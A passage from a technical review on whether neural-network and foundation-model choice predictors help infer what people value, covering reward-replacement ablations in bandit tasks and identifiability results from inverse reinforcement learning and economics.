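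The networks did more than predict that the chooser would repeat its last choice. At every reward weight, all three predicted better than four simple baselines, including one based on how often choosers stay and one based on how often they move from each option to each other option. The networks may have inferred the payoffs from the pattern of choices or found other regularities, but the scores don't show which.

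### Replacing one chooser's rewards with another's

In the main test, Xie gave the networks trained with rewards mismatched histories, which combined each simulated chooser's own choices with the full sequence of rewards that another chooser had earned. For example, if the first chooser chose left on trial 40 and earned 70, and the second earned 35 on that trial, the model's input showed a left choice that earned 35. Xie paired the choosers in 20 different ways and did not refit any model. The true rule received the same mismatched histories, so the change in its probabilities is the correct response to them.

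At full reward weight, replacing the rewards with the other chooser's raised the true rule's NLL by 2.067, the recurrent network's by 0.458, Llama's by 0.194 and the Transformer's by 0.084. With the original rewards, Llama had predicted almost as well as the true rule (0.392 against about 0.356), so this difference could not be predicted from its ordinary score. After the replacement, the true rule's NLL was 2.423, much worse than guessing, because the other chooser's payoffs usually favored a different option. Llama's NLL was 0.586, so it still predicted the original choices well even though the rewards in its input no longer supported them.

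A rise in NLL is a crude measure, since a model can have the right average rise and still change its predictions on the wrong trials. Xie therefore also compared the changes option by option. Let *v*(*a*) be the probability of option *a* with the replaced rewards minus its probability with the original ones. The response error is

$$\mathcal{E} = \text{average of }\ \frac{1}{2}\sum_a \big|\,v_{\text{model}}(a) - v_{\text{true}}(a)\,\big|$$

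over all choosers, trials and pairings. Suppose the replacement moves the true rule's favourite from left to right, so that left falls by 0.9 and right rises by 0.9. If the model lowers left by 0.3 and raises right by 0.3, its error on that trial is half of 0.6 + 0.6, or 0.6. If it doesn't change at all, its error is 0.9.

| Model at full reward weight | NLL with the original rewards | Response error |
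|---|---|---|
| True rule | about 0.356 | 0 |
| Llama, fine-tuned | 0.392 | 0.539 |
| Recurrent network | 0.412 | 0.501 |
| Transformer | 0.463 | 0.592 |
| Simple RL model | 0.556 | 0.407 |

The simple RL model predicts choices least accurately but has the smallest error in how it responds to reward. At reward weights of 0.7, 0.9 and 1, its negative log-likelihood was worse than Llama's and its response error was smaller, with confidence intervals supporting both differences. At lower weights, where habit matters more, a model without habit can approximate the chooser poorly.

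A model whose predictions never changed would have an average error of about 0.57. The true rule gives almost every option a probability of either 92.5% or 2.5%, so its two NLLs imply that the replacement changed which option was most probable under the rule on roughly 64% of trials. The unchanging model would have an error of 0.9 on those trials and 0 on the rest. By this estimate, the Transformer did no better than the unchanging model, and Llama did only slightly better. The simple RL model did clearly better, with an error of 0.407, but was still far from accurate.

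The correctly specified rule, fitted to each chooser, came much closer to the true rule's response to reward. In the validation data, replacing the rewards raised its NLL by 1.873, compared with 2.060 for the true rule. Its parameters were often uncertain, however. When the true reward weight was 0.1, the weights that fitted a chooser's first 150 trials almost equally well spanned 0.44 on average, nearly half of the possible range. At full weight, they spanned only 0.07. Even a researcher who knows the right form of rule may therefore be unable to tell from 150 choices how much a chooser with strong habits relies on reward.

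### A task where Llama responds better than the simple rule

Xie's second task shows that hand-written rules do not always respond to reward more faithfully than networks. The choosers search eight maps, each a grid of 25 squares, and make 20 choices on each map. Neighbouring squares have similar payoffs, and the true rule learns from this similarity. At reward weights below 1, it also tends to choose squares close to the last one.

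At full reward weight, replacing the rewards raised the true rule's NLL by 1.504. It raised Llama's by 0.715, the recurrent network's by 0.429 and the Transformer's by 0.015, so all three still responded too little. But Llama now did better than the simple RL model on both measures, with an NLL of 1.946 against 2.182 and a response error of 0.368 against 0.487. Llama's response error was lower than the simple RL model's at every reward weight above zero.

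The simple RL model updates only the square that the chooser visited, so a changed payoff on one square does not affect its predictions for neighbouring squares. In the four-armed bandit, it uses the same delta rule as the simulated choosers, which probably explains much of its success there. A model's success depends on whether its structure matches the chooser's, and a simple model can have the wrong structure.

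Xie tested the effect of this match by using neural networks to generate the choices. When a previously trained recurrent network replaced the hand-written rule, new recurrent networks predicted its choices better than the simple RL model in all 21 conditions, but had the smaller response error in only 12. Better prediction again did not guarantee a response to reward closer to the chooser's, even though the delta rule no longer generated the data. These network choosers responded much less to rewards than the hand-written ones, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of a matching structure.

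### When an ablation exaggerates the effect of reward

An ablation can also make rewards seem more important than they are. In the four-armed bandit, deleting the rewards from the Transformer's input raised its NLL by 0.257 for choosers with a reward weight of zero. Rewards did not influence those choosers, so the whole increase came from disrupting the model's input. Masking the payoffs in Centaur's transcripts could have the same effect, which is another reason not to treat Oh and Gobet's average as a measure of how much people relied on their payoffs.

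The result also depends on how the rewards are changed. When Xie deleted the reward information by setting every reward to 50, instead of replacing the rewards with another chooser's, the true rule's NLL at full weight rose by 1.043, about half as much as before. The Transformer responded more to deletion (0.220) than to replacement (0.094), while Llama responded more to replacement (0.206) than to deletion (0.152). Because even the true rule's NLL rises by different amounts under the two changes, no single number from an ablation can be the chooser's reward dependence. Researchers can learn about a chooser from an ablation only if they know what the right response to that change would be.

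### What a weak response means for the person

A fitted model may respond weakly to reward even when the person it models responds strongly. Suppose a clinic fits one network to depressed patients and another to healthy volunteers, replaces the rewards in both networks' inputs, and finds that the predictions for patients change less. This ablation can't show whether the patients care less about reward, learn more slowly from it, or respond to it just as much but repeat choices in longer runs, which would let their network predict well from past choices alone.

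If a network underestimates how strongly choices follow payoffs, a researcher who uses its responses to infer how much the chooser values a payoff will underestimate that value. The error can be large even when the network predicts held-out choices almost as well as possible, as Llama did.

Xie's study has several limits. The choosers are simulated, and people's choices may reflect their rewards less strongly. The rule for the four-armed bandit nearly always picks the option with the highest score, so a tiny difference in value can raise an option's probability of being chosen from 2.5% to 92.5%. Few people would respond so abruptly, and a smoother rule might have given a smaller gap between the networks' response to reward and the simulated choosers' response. Xie fine-tuned Llama only once per condition and didn't test Centaur, whose training on many experiments might have taught it more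 about how payoffs affect choices.

The replacement is also artificial because the test keeps the original choices, while a chooser who received someone else's payoffs would soon start choosing differently. The networks therefore receive histories in which a chooser who is supposed to follow rewards stays with a poorly rewarded option. Such histories were rare in their training data. Xie acknowledges that the test does not measure the effect of changing a live chooser's rewards. It does clearly show that a model can respond weakly to reward when the chooser does not, so the chooser's response has to be checked separately.

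Open-loop simulation, which Eckstein and colleagues used to test Memory-ANN, partly tests whether a model responds to reward as people do, because the model makes its own choices and cannot rely on the participant's. Centaur earned about as many points as people did in the Horizon Task, which it could hardly have done without using the payoffs. But two choosers can earn similar totals while responding quite differently to a particular payoff.

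### A test with people

A randomised experiment could directly measure people's response to reward. Participants would play an ordinary drifting four-armed bandit for 150 trials. On 30 randomly chosen trials, the computer would add 20 points to the payoff or subtract 20, with equal probability, and participants would see and receive the altered payoff. Because chance alone decides the direction, the difference between their choices after an increase and after a decrease is the effect of the payoff, whatever their habits.

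The researchers would then give each fitted model the same histories, including the altered payoffs, and record its prediction for the next trial. Suppose people repeat their choice 75% of the time after an increase and 45% after a decrease, while the model's average predictions are 64% and 56%. Both pairs average 60%, but the effect is 30 percentage points in people and 8 in the model. With 300 participants there would be 9,000 altered trials, enough to estimate the human effect to within about two percentage points if differences between people are ignored.

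The comparison should use the first choice after each altered payoff. By the second choice, the model's input includes the participant's reaction to the payoff, so the model could predict well without responding to the payoff itself. To study longer effects, researchers would have to let the model make its own choices from the altered trial onwards and compare them with people's choices.

Changing payoffs by coin flip also keeps differences between choosers from being mistaken for effects of reward, because every chooser has the same chance of an increase. Ordinary data lack this protection. At a reward weight of 0.1, Xie's simulated choosers who nearly always switched earned more than those who nearly always stayed. In the pooled data, high payoffs therefore seemed to make choosers *less* likely to repeat a choice, although the simulated rule makes them more likely to do so.

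The researchers should train one set of models on data that include such random changes and another on ordinary data. If only the first set matches people's responses, better training data could solve the problem. If neither does, the networks need a different structure or training objective. Existing datasets allow a weaker version of this test, because the payoffs in Eckstein and colleagues' task varied randomly around each picture's average. But the standard deviation was only 4 points, so lucky and unlucky payoffs would differ too little to affect most choices much.

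## Whether an accurate choice model helps to infer what the chooser values

A model may reproduce exactly how a participant's choices respond to reward, but a researcher still has to infer from those responses how much the participant values the reward. That inference can fail even with perfect data.

Say the participant has just chosen option A. After a win, her log-odds of choosing A again are 2.0 (a probability of 88%). After a blank, a trial that pays nothing, they are 0.4 (60%). The researcher assumes that these log-odds are the sum of a tendency to repeat the last choice, *k*, and the worth of the outcome, *u*. With two measurements and three unknowns, many combinations fit perfectly, including these:

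| Tendency to repeat, *k* | Worth of a win | Worth of a blank | Chance of choosing A after a win if the keys swap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 1.6 | 0 | 77% |
| 1.2 | 0.8 | −0.8 | 40% |
| 2.0 | 0 | −1.6 | 12% |

She likes winning and has only a weak habit in the top row, but in the bottom row she is indifferent to winning, dislikes blanks and has a strong habit. Only the difference in value between a win and a blank, 1.6, is the same in every row. More trials or a better network would make the estimates of 2.0 and 0.4 more precise, but would not show which row is correct.

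An extra observation could tell the three rows apart. Suppose her tendency to repeat is a habit of pressing the same key. On some randomly chosen trials, the experimenter swaps the keys, so that she has to press the other one to choose A again. The habit now works against A, and the log-odds of choosing A become *u* − *k*. As the last column shows, the three rows then predict very different choices. If the swap changes nothing, either she has no habit or her habit is to choose the same picture rather than press the same key, and the researcher needs another test. The researcher could offer her a choice between a guaranteed blank and an equally long pause with no outcome, defining the pause as worth zero. She would be indifferent in the top row and prefer the pause in the other two.

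A classical model that codes a blank as 0 selects the top row by convention. Even then, the 1.6 depends on both worth and how consistently she acts on her preferences.

### Rewards that behaviour leaves undetermined

Ng and Russell gave this problem a general form in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (2000). In inverse reinforcement learning (IRL), researchers try to infer the reward behind observed behaviour. Ng and Russell characterised the set of all rewards for which a given behaviour is optimal. This set always includes a reward of zero for everything, because every behaviour is then equally good.

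Other members of the set look more like rival psychological explanations. Suppose a rat usually takes the left of two doors and finds water behind it. Water may be worth 1 to the rat and the doors nothing, or going through the left door may be worth 1 and the water nothing. Rawat and Rust (2026), in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, survey IRL and its counterpart in economics, and give a recipe for constructing such alternatives:

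$$r'(s,a) = r(s,a) + \delta\,\mathbb{E}\big[h(s_{\text{next}})\big] - h(s)$$

Here *r*(*s*, *a*) is the reward for action *a* in situation *s*, and δ is the discount factor, which sets how much a reward one step later counts relative to one now. The function *h* can assign any number to each situation. If δ is 1, and *h* is 1 in the room with the water and 0 elsewhere, the reward for taking the left door rises by 1 and the reward for drinking falls by 1. This turns a rat that wants water into one that likes the left door. The total reward along each route stays the same, so the two rats behave identically.

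If the experimenter moves the water behind the right door, a rat that wants water changes doors after discovering the move, while a rat that likes the left door does not. More generally, Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021) proved that if a chooser follows a softmax rule, observing it in two sufficiently different environments, or under two discount factors, determines its reward up to a constant.

### Separating wants from errors

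The result of Cao and colleagues applies when the researcher knows how the chooser turns wants into choices. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, considered the case where the researcher doesn't know this. They describe a chooser as a reward and a "planner", which turns any reward into behaviour and contains all the chooser's biases and mistakes. If the planner can be anything, every reward is compatible with every behaviour, because some planner would turn that reward into that behaviour.

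Armstrong and Mindermann found that choosing the simplest pair that fits the behaviour does not help. They measured simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces the pair. A program that produces the behaviour needs only a few more lines to produce any of three absurd pairs. In the first, the chooser wants nothing but behaves the same way anyway. In the second, she wants to do everything she does, and always succeeds. In the third, she wants to avoid every action she takes, and always fails. They argue, but do not prove, that a sensible account of a person's wants and biases would need a longer program than these.

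Another of their results does not depend on that argument. Whatever the sensible account is, reversing both parts of it gives a chooser that has the opposite wants and picks whatever serves them worst. In a softmax model, this means changing the sign of both Q and β. Option values of 0.65 and 0.5 with β = 4 give the first option a probability of 0.65, and values of −0.65 and −0.5 with β = −4 give it exactly the same probability. The reversed account takes about as long to write down as the original and predicts the same behaviour in every environment, so moving the water would not tell the two apart.

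Researchers exclude the reversed chooser by requiring β to be positive. Armstrong and Mindermann call this kind of requirement a normative assumption, because it expresses a view of what behaviour is reasonable and does not follow from observations alone. It is easy to accept in a bandit task, since hardly anyone would believe that participants dislike points and collect them by mistake. It is harder to decide how much of a choice reflects habit and how much reflects worth, because people do have habits and every row of the opening table describes a believable person. Armstrong and Mindermann assume that the observer already predicts the chooser perfectly, so a more accurate network would not settle either question.

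### How a wrong choice rule distorts the inferred reward

Choice models still matter for inferring value, because inferring worth from choices requires a rule for how worth affects choices. Suppose the top row of the table is true, but the researcher uses a rule with no tendency to repeat and codes a blank as 0. The rule attributes the whole 2.0 to the win, so the estimated worth is 25% too high. It also predicts that she repeats only 50% of her choices after a blank, when she repeats 60%. The main argument that accurate models help is that a flexible model trained on her choices would predict the 60%, which would show the researcher that the rule is missing a term.

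Simulations suggest that such distortions can be large. *Human irrationality* (2021) simulated choosers with several kinds of irrationality in randomly generated decision problems and in a driving task. It compared inference that used the correct model of each chooser with inference that always assumed noisy rationality, the softmax rule with a fixed β of 10. Assuming the wrong model worsened inference far more than differences between the kinds of irrationality did. For example, one simulated chooser looked at most four steps ahead on a grid, so it headed for a nearby reward without noticing a more distant one. An observer who assumed noisy rationality would conclude that the nearby reward was almost as good as the distant one, or better.

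Some errors in the rule are less harmful. If the researcher assumes a β twice as large as the true one, all the inferred differences in worth are half as large as they should be, but the options are still ranked correctly. A wrong discount factor can reverse the ranking. Someone who multiplies the value of a reward by 0.9 for each trial of delay will prefer 10 points now to 18 points ten trials later, because the later reward counts as only 6.3 points. A researcher who assumes no discounting will infer that the 18 points are worth less to her than the 10.

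Skalse and Abate have studied which errors matter in general. Their *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) examines the exact conditions under which each standard model of behaviour tolerates a given kind of error. *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (2024) analyses how far the inferred reward can be from the true one when there are such errors, including when a parameter of the model is wrong or the observed behaviour is slightly off. They argue that no model of human behaviour will ever be free of these errors. Researchers therefore need to know which ones the reward estimate can tolerate.

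Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022), in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, proved one discouraging result and one encouraging one. The discouraging result applies to tasks with continuous actions, such as steering. For any assumed model and any dataset, they could construct a chooser whose behaviour is arbitrarily close to the model's but whose true reward is far from the inferred one, with a squared error in the reward's parameters of more than half the largest possible value. But the construction is contrived, because it changes the chooser's behaviour at exactly the actions in the dataset.

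The encouraging result adds a condition called strong log-concavity. Roughly, it excludes choosers for whom raising a reward first makes an option less attractive and later more attractive. If someone already prefers chocolate to vanilla, for example, making chocolate better should never make her switch to vanilla. The average error then has a bound:

$$\mathbb{E}\,\|\tilde\theta - \theta^*\|^2 \;\le\; \frac{2}{c}\; \times\; \text{average divergence between the true and assumed choice rules}$$

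Here θ\* denotes the true reward parameters, θ̃ the inferred ones, and *c* the strength of the log-concavity. Halving the divergence halves the bound. Hong and colleagues also tested simulated biases in grid worlds and in Lunar Lander, a spacecraft-landing game, and used recordings of real players. Small errors in the human model did not lead to large errors in the inferred reward when the condition was likely to hold.

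This is good support for improving choice rules, but it does not show that better predictions of choice improve the inferred reward. The divergence in the bound compares the two rules *at the true reward*, which the researcher does not know. Suppose again that the top row of the opening table is true, but the researcher fixes *k* at 2.0. With the true worths, this rule would predict log-odds of 3.6 and 2.0, and its divergence from her behaviour would average about 0.17 per trial if wins and blanks were equally common. But the researcher estimates the worths from her choices, gets 0 and −1.6, and fits the choices perfectly, so the error that distorts the inferred reward does not affect the predictive score. Hong and colleagues also assume that the data would determine the reward if the rule were correct, which is often not the case in experiments with one kind of outcome.

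### Learning the biases along with the reward

A researcher who does not know the choice rule might try to learn it and the reward together. Shah and colleagues investigated this in *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases* (2019), using demonstrations from many similar tasks. According to Armstrong and Mindermann, the approach relied on two assumptions. One was that the chooser's planner is close to noisy rationality, so a flexible planner can start there and adapt to her systematic mistakes. The other was that the planner can first learn from examples with known rewards. Hong and colleagues summarise the outcome as showing that it is difficult to learn biases without such prior knowledge. Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem would lead one to expect this, since behaviour alone cannot determine both the planner and the reward.

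*Supervised Reward Inference* (2025) goes further by not assuming that behaviour comes from any particular learning or control algorithm. Its method is supervised, so it instead needs training examples in which the reward is already known. Psychologists could produce some by paying participants different amounts of cash for different tokens and recording how their choices change. A network trained on such data could estimate what an outcome with no assigned cash value, such as a snack, is worth to a new participant. The estimate would depend on the assumption that people pursue snacks in the same way as cash.

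### Estimating choices first and utilities second

Economists have long had a way to combine a flexible model of choice with explicit utilities. *Conditional Choice Probabilities and the Estimation of Dynamic Models* (Hotz and Miller, 1993) first estimates the probability of each choice in each situation from how often people make it, without a theory of why they do. It then converts these probabilities into utilities under stated assumptions. The method was meant to save computation, because the older one had to solve the chooser's planning problem again for every candidate set of utilities. A recurrent network or a foundation model could carry out the first step, with the participant's history as the situation.

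Imagine a gambler who can either play a machine once more or leave for good. The machine never changes, and she plays on 80% of the time. Assume that leaving is worth 0 and that she follows a softmax rule with β = 1. Her log-odds of playing on are ln(0.8/0.2), or 1.39. This is the value of playing on, including everything that may follow. The softmax rule also gives a value for having the choice at all, ln(*e*^1.39 + *e*^0), or 1.61. If she plays, she will face the same choice again on the next trial, so the worth of one play is

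$$u = 1.39 - 1.61\,\delta$$

| Assumed discount factor, δ | Assumed worth of leaving | Inferred worth of one play |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1.39 |
| 0.5 | 0 | 0.58 |
| 0.9 | 0 | −0.06 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 1.08 |

Every row predicts that she plays on exactly 80% of the time. If she cares a lot about the future, she may even find playing slightly unpleasant on average. In the economists' version of softmax, her preferences vary from moment to moment, and staying lets her play later when she feels like it.

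Magnac and Thesmar (2002), in *Identifying Dynamic Discrete Decision Processes*, built on this method to show that choice patterns do not determine utilities uniquely, even if the researcher knows the distribution of these momentary preferences. Researchers usually solve this by taking the discount factor and the worth of one option in each situation from outside the data. Rawat and Rust, who call that option the anchor action, warn that a wrong anchor leads to wrong rewards even when the model fits the choices perfectly, and that predictions for changed conditions may then fail as well.

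Some settings provide a believable anchor, an assumption that fixes part of the answer so that another part can be learned from behaviour. Rawat and Rust describe a study by Lee and colleagues (2026) of people reading serial fiction, in which a neural network processes the text of the chapters. Readers can stop at any time, and the researchers assume that stopping ends the story and is worth nothing further. This lets them estimate the value of reading on at each chapter. In another study in the survey, the researchers assumed that tennis players want only to win the game, and inferred what servers believe about where to aim. Participants in a bandit task who must choose on every trial have no comparable option to leave, so the right anchor is less obvious.

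### How an accurate network can hinder

Rawat and Rust point out that anyone can turn an accurate choice model into a reward function by taking the logarithm of its probabilities. In the opening example, choosing A again after a win would have a reward of ln 0.88, or −0.13, and switching a reward of −2.13. A softmax chooser with these rewards would behave exactly like the participant. But the rewards only restate her probabilities, so they include her habit as if it were part of what she wants. If the experimenter swapped the keys, these rewards could give the wrong prediction.

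A network used on its own would fit well whether the participant's choices came from habit, error or the options' worth, so there would be no misfit after blanks to reveal a missing term. It is therefore helpful beside the rule but potentially misleading as a replacement for it.

Small errors in prediction can also produce large errors in estimates of worth. Suppose a participant repeats her choice 98% of the time after a large win, but a network predicts 95%. The network's average NLL on these trials is 0.110 and the best possible score is 0.098, so the difference would be easy to overlook. But the network's log-odds are 2.94 instead of 3.89, and an estimate of worth based on them would be about a quarter too small. In Xie's simulations, networks with good scores also responded too weakly to replaced rewards, which would make differences in worth look even smaller.

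### Choosers who are still learning

Many IRL methods assume that the chooser already knows which options are good. A participant in a bandit task is still learning this, so her early choices reflect ignorance as well as preference. In *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent*, Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues (2026) worked out mathematically what an observer can infer about such a learner from seeing her choices but not her rewards. They considered two kinds of learner.

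One chooser is a no-regret learner, which means that the average reward she misses per trial, compared with always taking the best option, shrinks towards zero. An observer can do almost as well as she does by treating her last choice as the best option. But the observer cannot in general find out how much better that option is than the others. Suppose she chooses the left option on every trial. Left may be worth 1 and the rest nothing, or all the options may be worth the same. More data of this kind would not help, so the observer's total error keeps growing in proportion to the number of trials.

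The other learner follows a softmax rule based on her current estimates, which gradually approach the true rewards. An observer who knows β can infer the options' relative worth by counting how often she chooses each one, taking logarithms and dividing by β. If she chooses one option 80% of the time and the other 20%, and β is 2, the inferred difference in worth is ln(4)/2, or 0.69. Abdel Sadek and colleagues proved that if her estimation errors add up to no more than about √*T* over *T* trials, the observer's average error shrinks at a rate close to 1/√*T*. The guarantee is weaker when she chooses some option very rarely.

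These results show that more predictable choices can reveal less about what the chooser values. The learner who always chooses left is perfectly predictable, with an NLL of zero, yet her choices contain almost no information about how much she values anything. The noisier learner is harder to predict, but how often she chooses inferior options indicates how much less she values them.

Applying the theorem to laboratory data requires strong assumptions. It assumes that each action has a fixed reward, whereas bandit payoffs usually vary, and Abdel Sadek and colleagues leave random rewards as an open question. It also assumes a softmax learner with no habits. If a real participant tended to repeat her choices, the procedure could count a long streak as evidence of strong preference. However, an experimenter knows what each choice paid, unlike the observer in the theorem.

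### Comparing outcomes with one another

A researcher often needs to know only what an outcome is worth compared with something else. Suppose that wins in the opening example can pay 10p, 20p or a snack, with these log-odds of choosing A again:

| Outcome | Log-odds of repeating | Difference from a blank |
|---|---|---|
| Blank | 0.4 | 0 |
| 10p | 1.2 | 0.8 |
| Snack | 1.6 | 1.2 |
| 20p | 2.0 | 1.6 |

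Subtracting the log-odds after a blank removes *k*, and dividing one difference by another removes the effect of how consistently she chooses. The difference for 10p is half the difference for 20p, so the value she places on money looks proportional to the amount over this range. The snack's difference is 1.2/1.6, or three quarters, of the difference for 20p, so the snack is worth about 15p to her. The answer is the same whichever row of the opening table is true, so the researcher does not have to choose between them.

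An accurate choice model helps a great deal with this kind of question. Real participants receive outcomes after different histories, and a network can estimate the log-odds after each outcome while taking the preceding trials into account. The calculation assumes that the participant's tendency to repeat a choice is the same after a snack as after money, that she treats both as equally good signs of what the option will deliver next, and that she does not get tired of snacks. An experimenter can make some of these assumptions more plausible by assigning outcomes at random and checking whether the ratio changes during the session.

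Accurate models help to infer what people value when the experiment varies what they can win, the researcher can defend the anchor, and the model responds to changed outcomes as the participants do. They hinder this inference when there is only one kind of reward, when rewards and habits usually favour the same choice, or when the researcher treats a network's output as a direct measure of value. Most bandit tasks used to compare models offer only points or one kind of payment. These tasks are suitable for testing predictions but are a poor basis for deciding which type of model is best for inferring value.

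### What each kind of model offers

| Model | What a researcher gains | What remains open |
|---|---|---|
| Classical RL model | Separate terms for worth, habit and consistency, any of which the researcher can fix or estimate | Whether the rule is right, since the effect of a missing term may end up in the estimate of worth |
| Hybrid model | Learned equations that can keep the effects of payoffs and past choices apart | Whether the learned Q measures worth or only the influence of payoffs on choice |
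| Tiny network | A plot of how each outcome changes the log-odds of the next choice | How much of each change reflects worth, habit or consistency |
| Foundation model | A benchmark for many tasks, including studies too small to train a network | How to represent worth, for which the model has no term |

A classical model is the most direct starting point for inferring reward, because its equation can include the assumption that makes worth identifiable. In the snack example, the researcher can set the worth of 20p to 1 and estimate the snack's worth relative to it. A network's accurate predictions can then show where the classical model's rule fails, without being treated as a measure of worth. An estimate that stays near 15p after the researcher adds forgetting or a choice kernel is more believable than one that jumps to 8p.

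Hybrids work best when the experiment varies the outcomes widely, as Peterson and colleagues did with their gambles. Their first hybrid's utility curve is probably the closest any of the flexible models has come to inferring what outcomes are worth to people, although no single curve captured everything that made people choose a gamble. In a bandit task, Memory-ANN's shifting Q is harder to use for comparing outcomes.

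Tiny networks are most useful for correcting the classical rule. For example, a researcher who left out the drift that Ji-An and colleagues found could mistake its effect for a dislike of blanks. Once the rule includes drift, the researcher can estimate the worth of outcomes in the usual way. Comparing several outcomes would probably take even more trials per person than these networks already need, because each outcome needs enough of its own trials.

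Foundation models can also be used to relate one person's choices in different tasks, as Asano and colleagues did with Cross-Centaur. This could help with inferring values because, by Cao and colleagues' theorem, different environments can rule out reward functions that fit the choices in a single task. But the theorem requires the person to want the same thing in both environments, which may not hold for points in a bandit task and money shared with a stranger. A better test would be to offer the same participants the same money and snacks in several tasks, estimate from one task how much money each participant would trade for a snack, and use that estimate to predict their choices in another.
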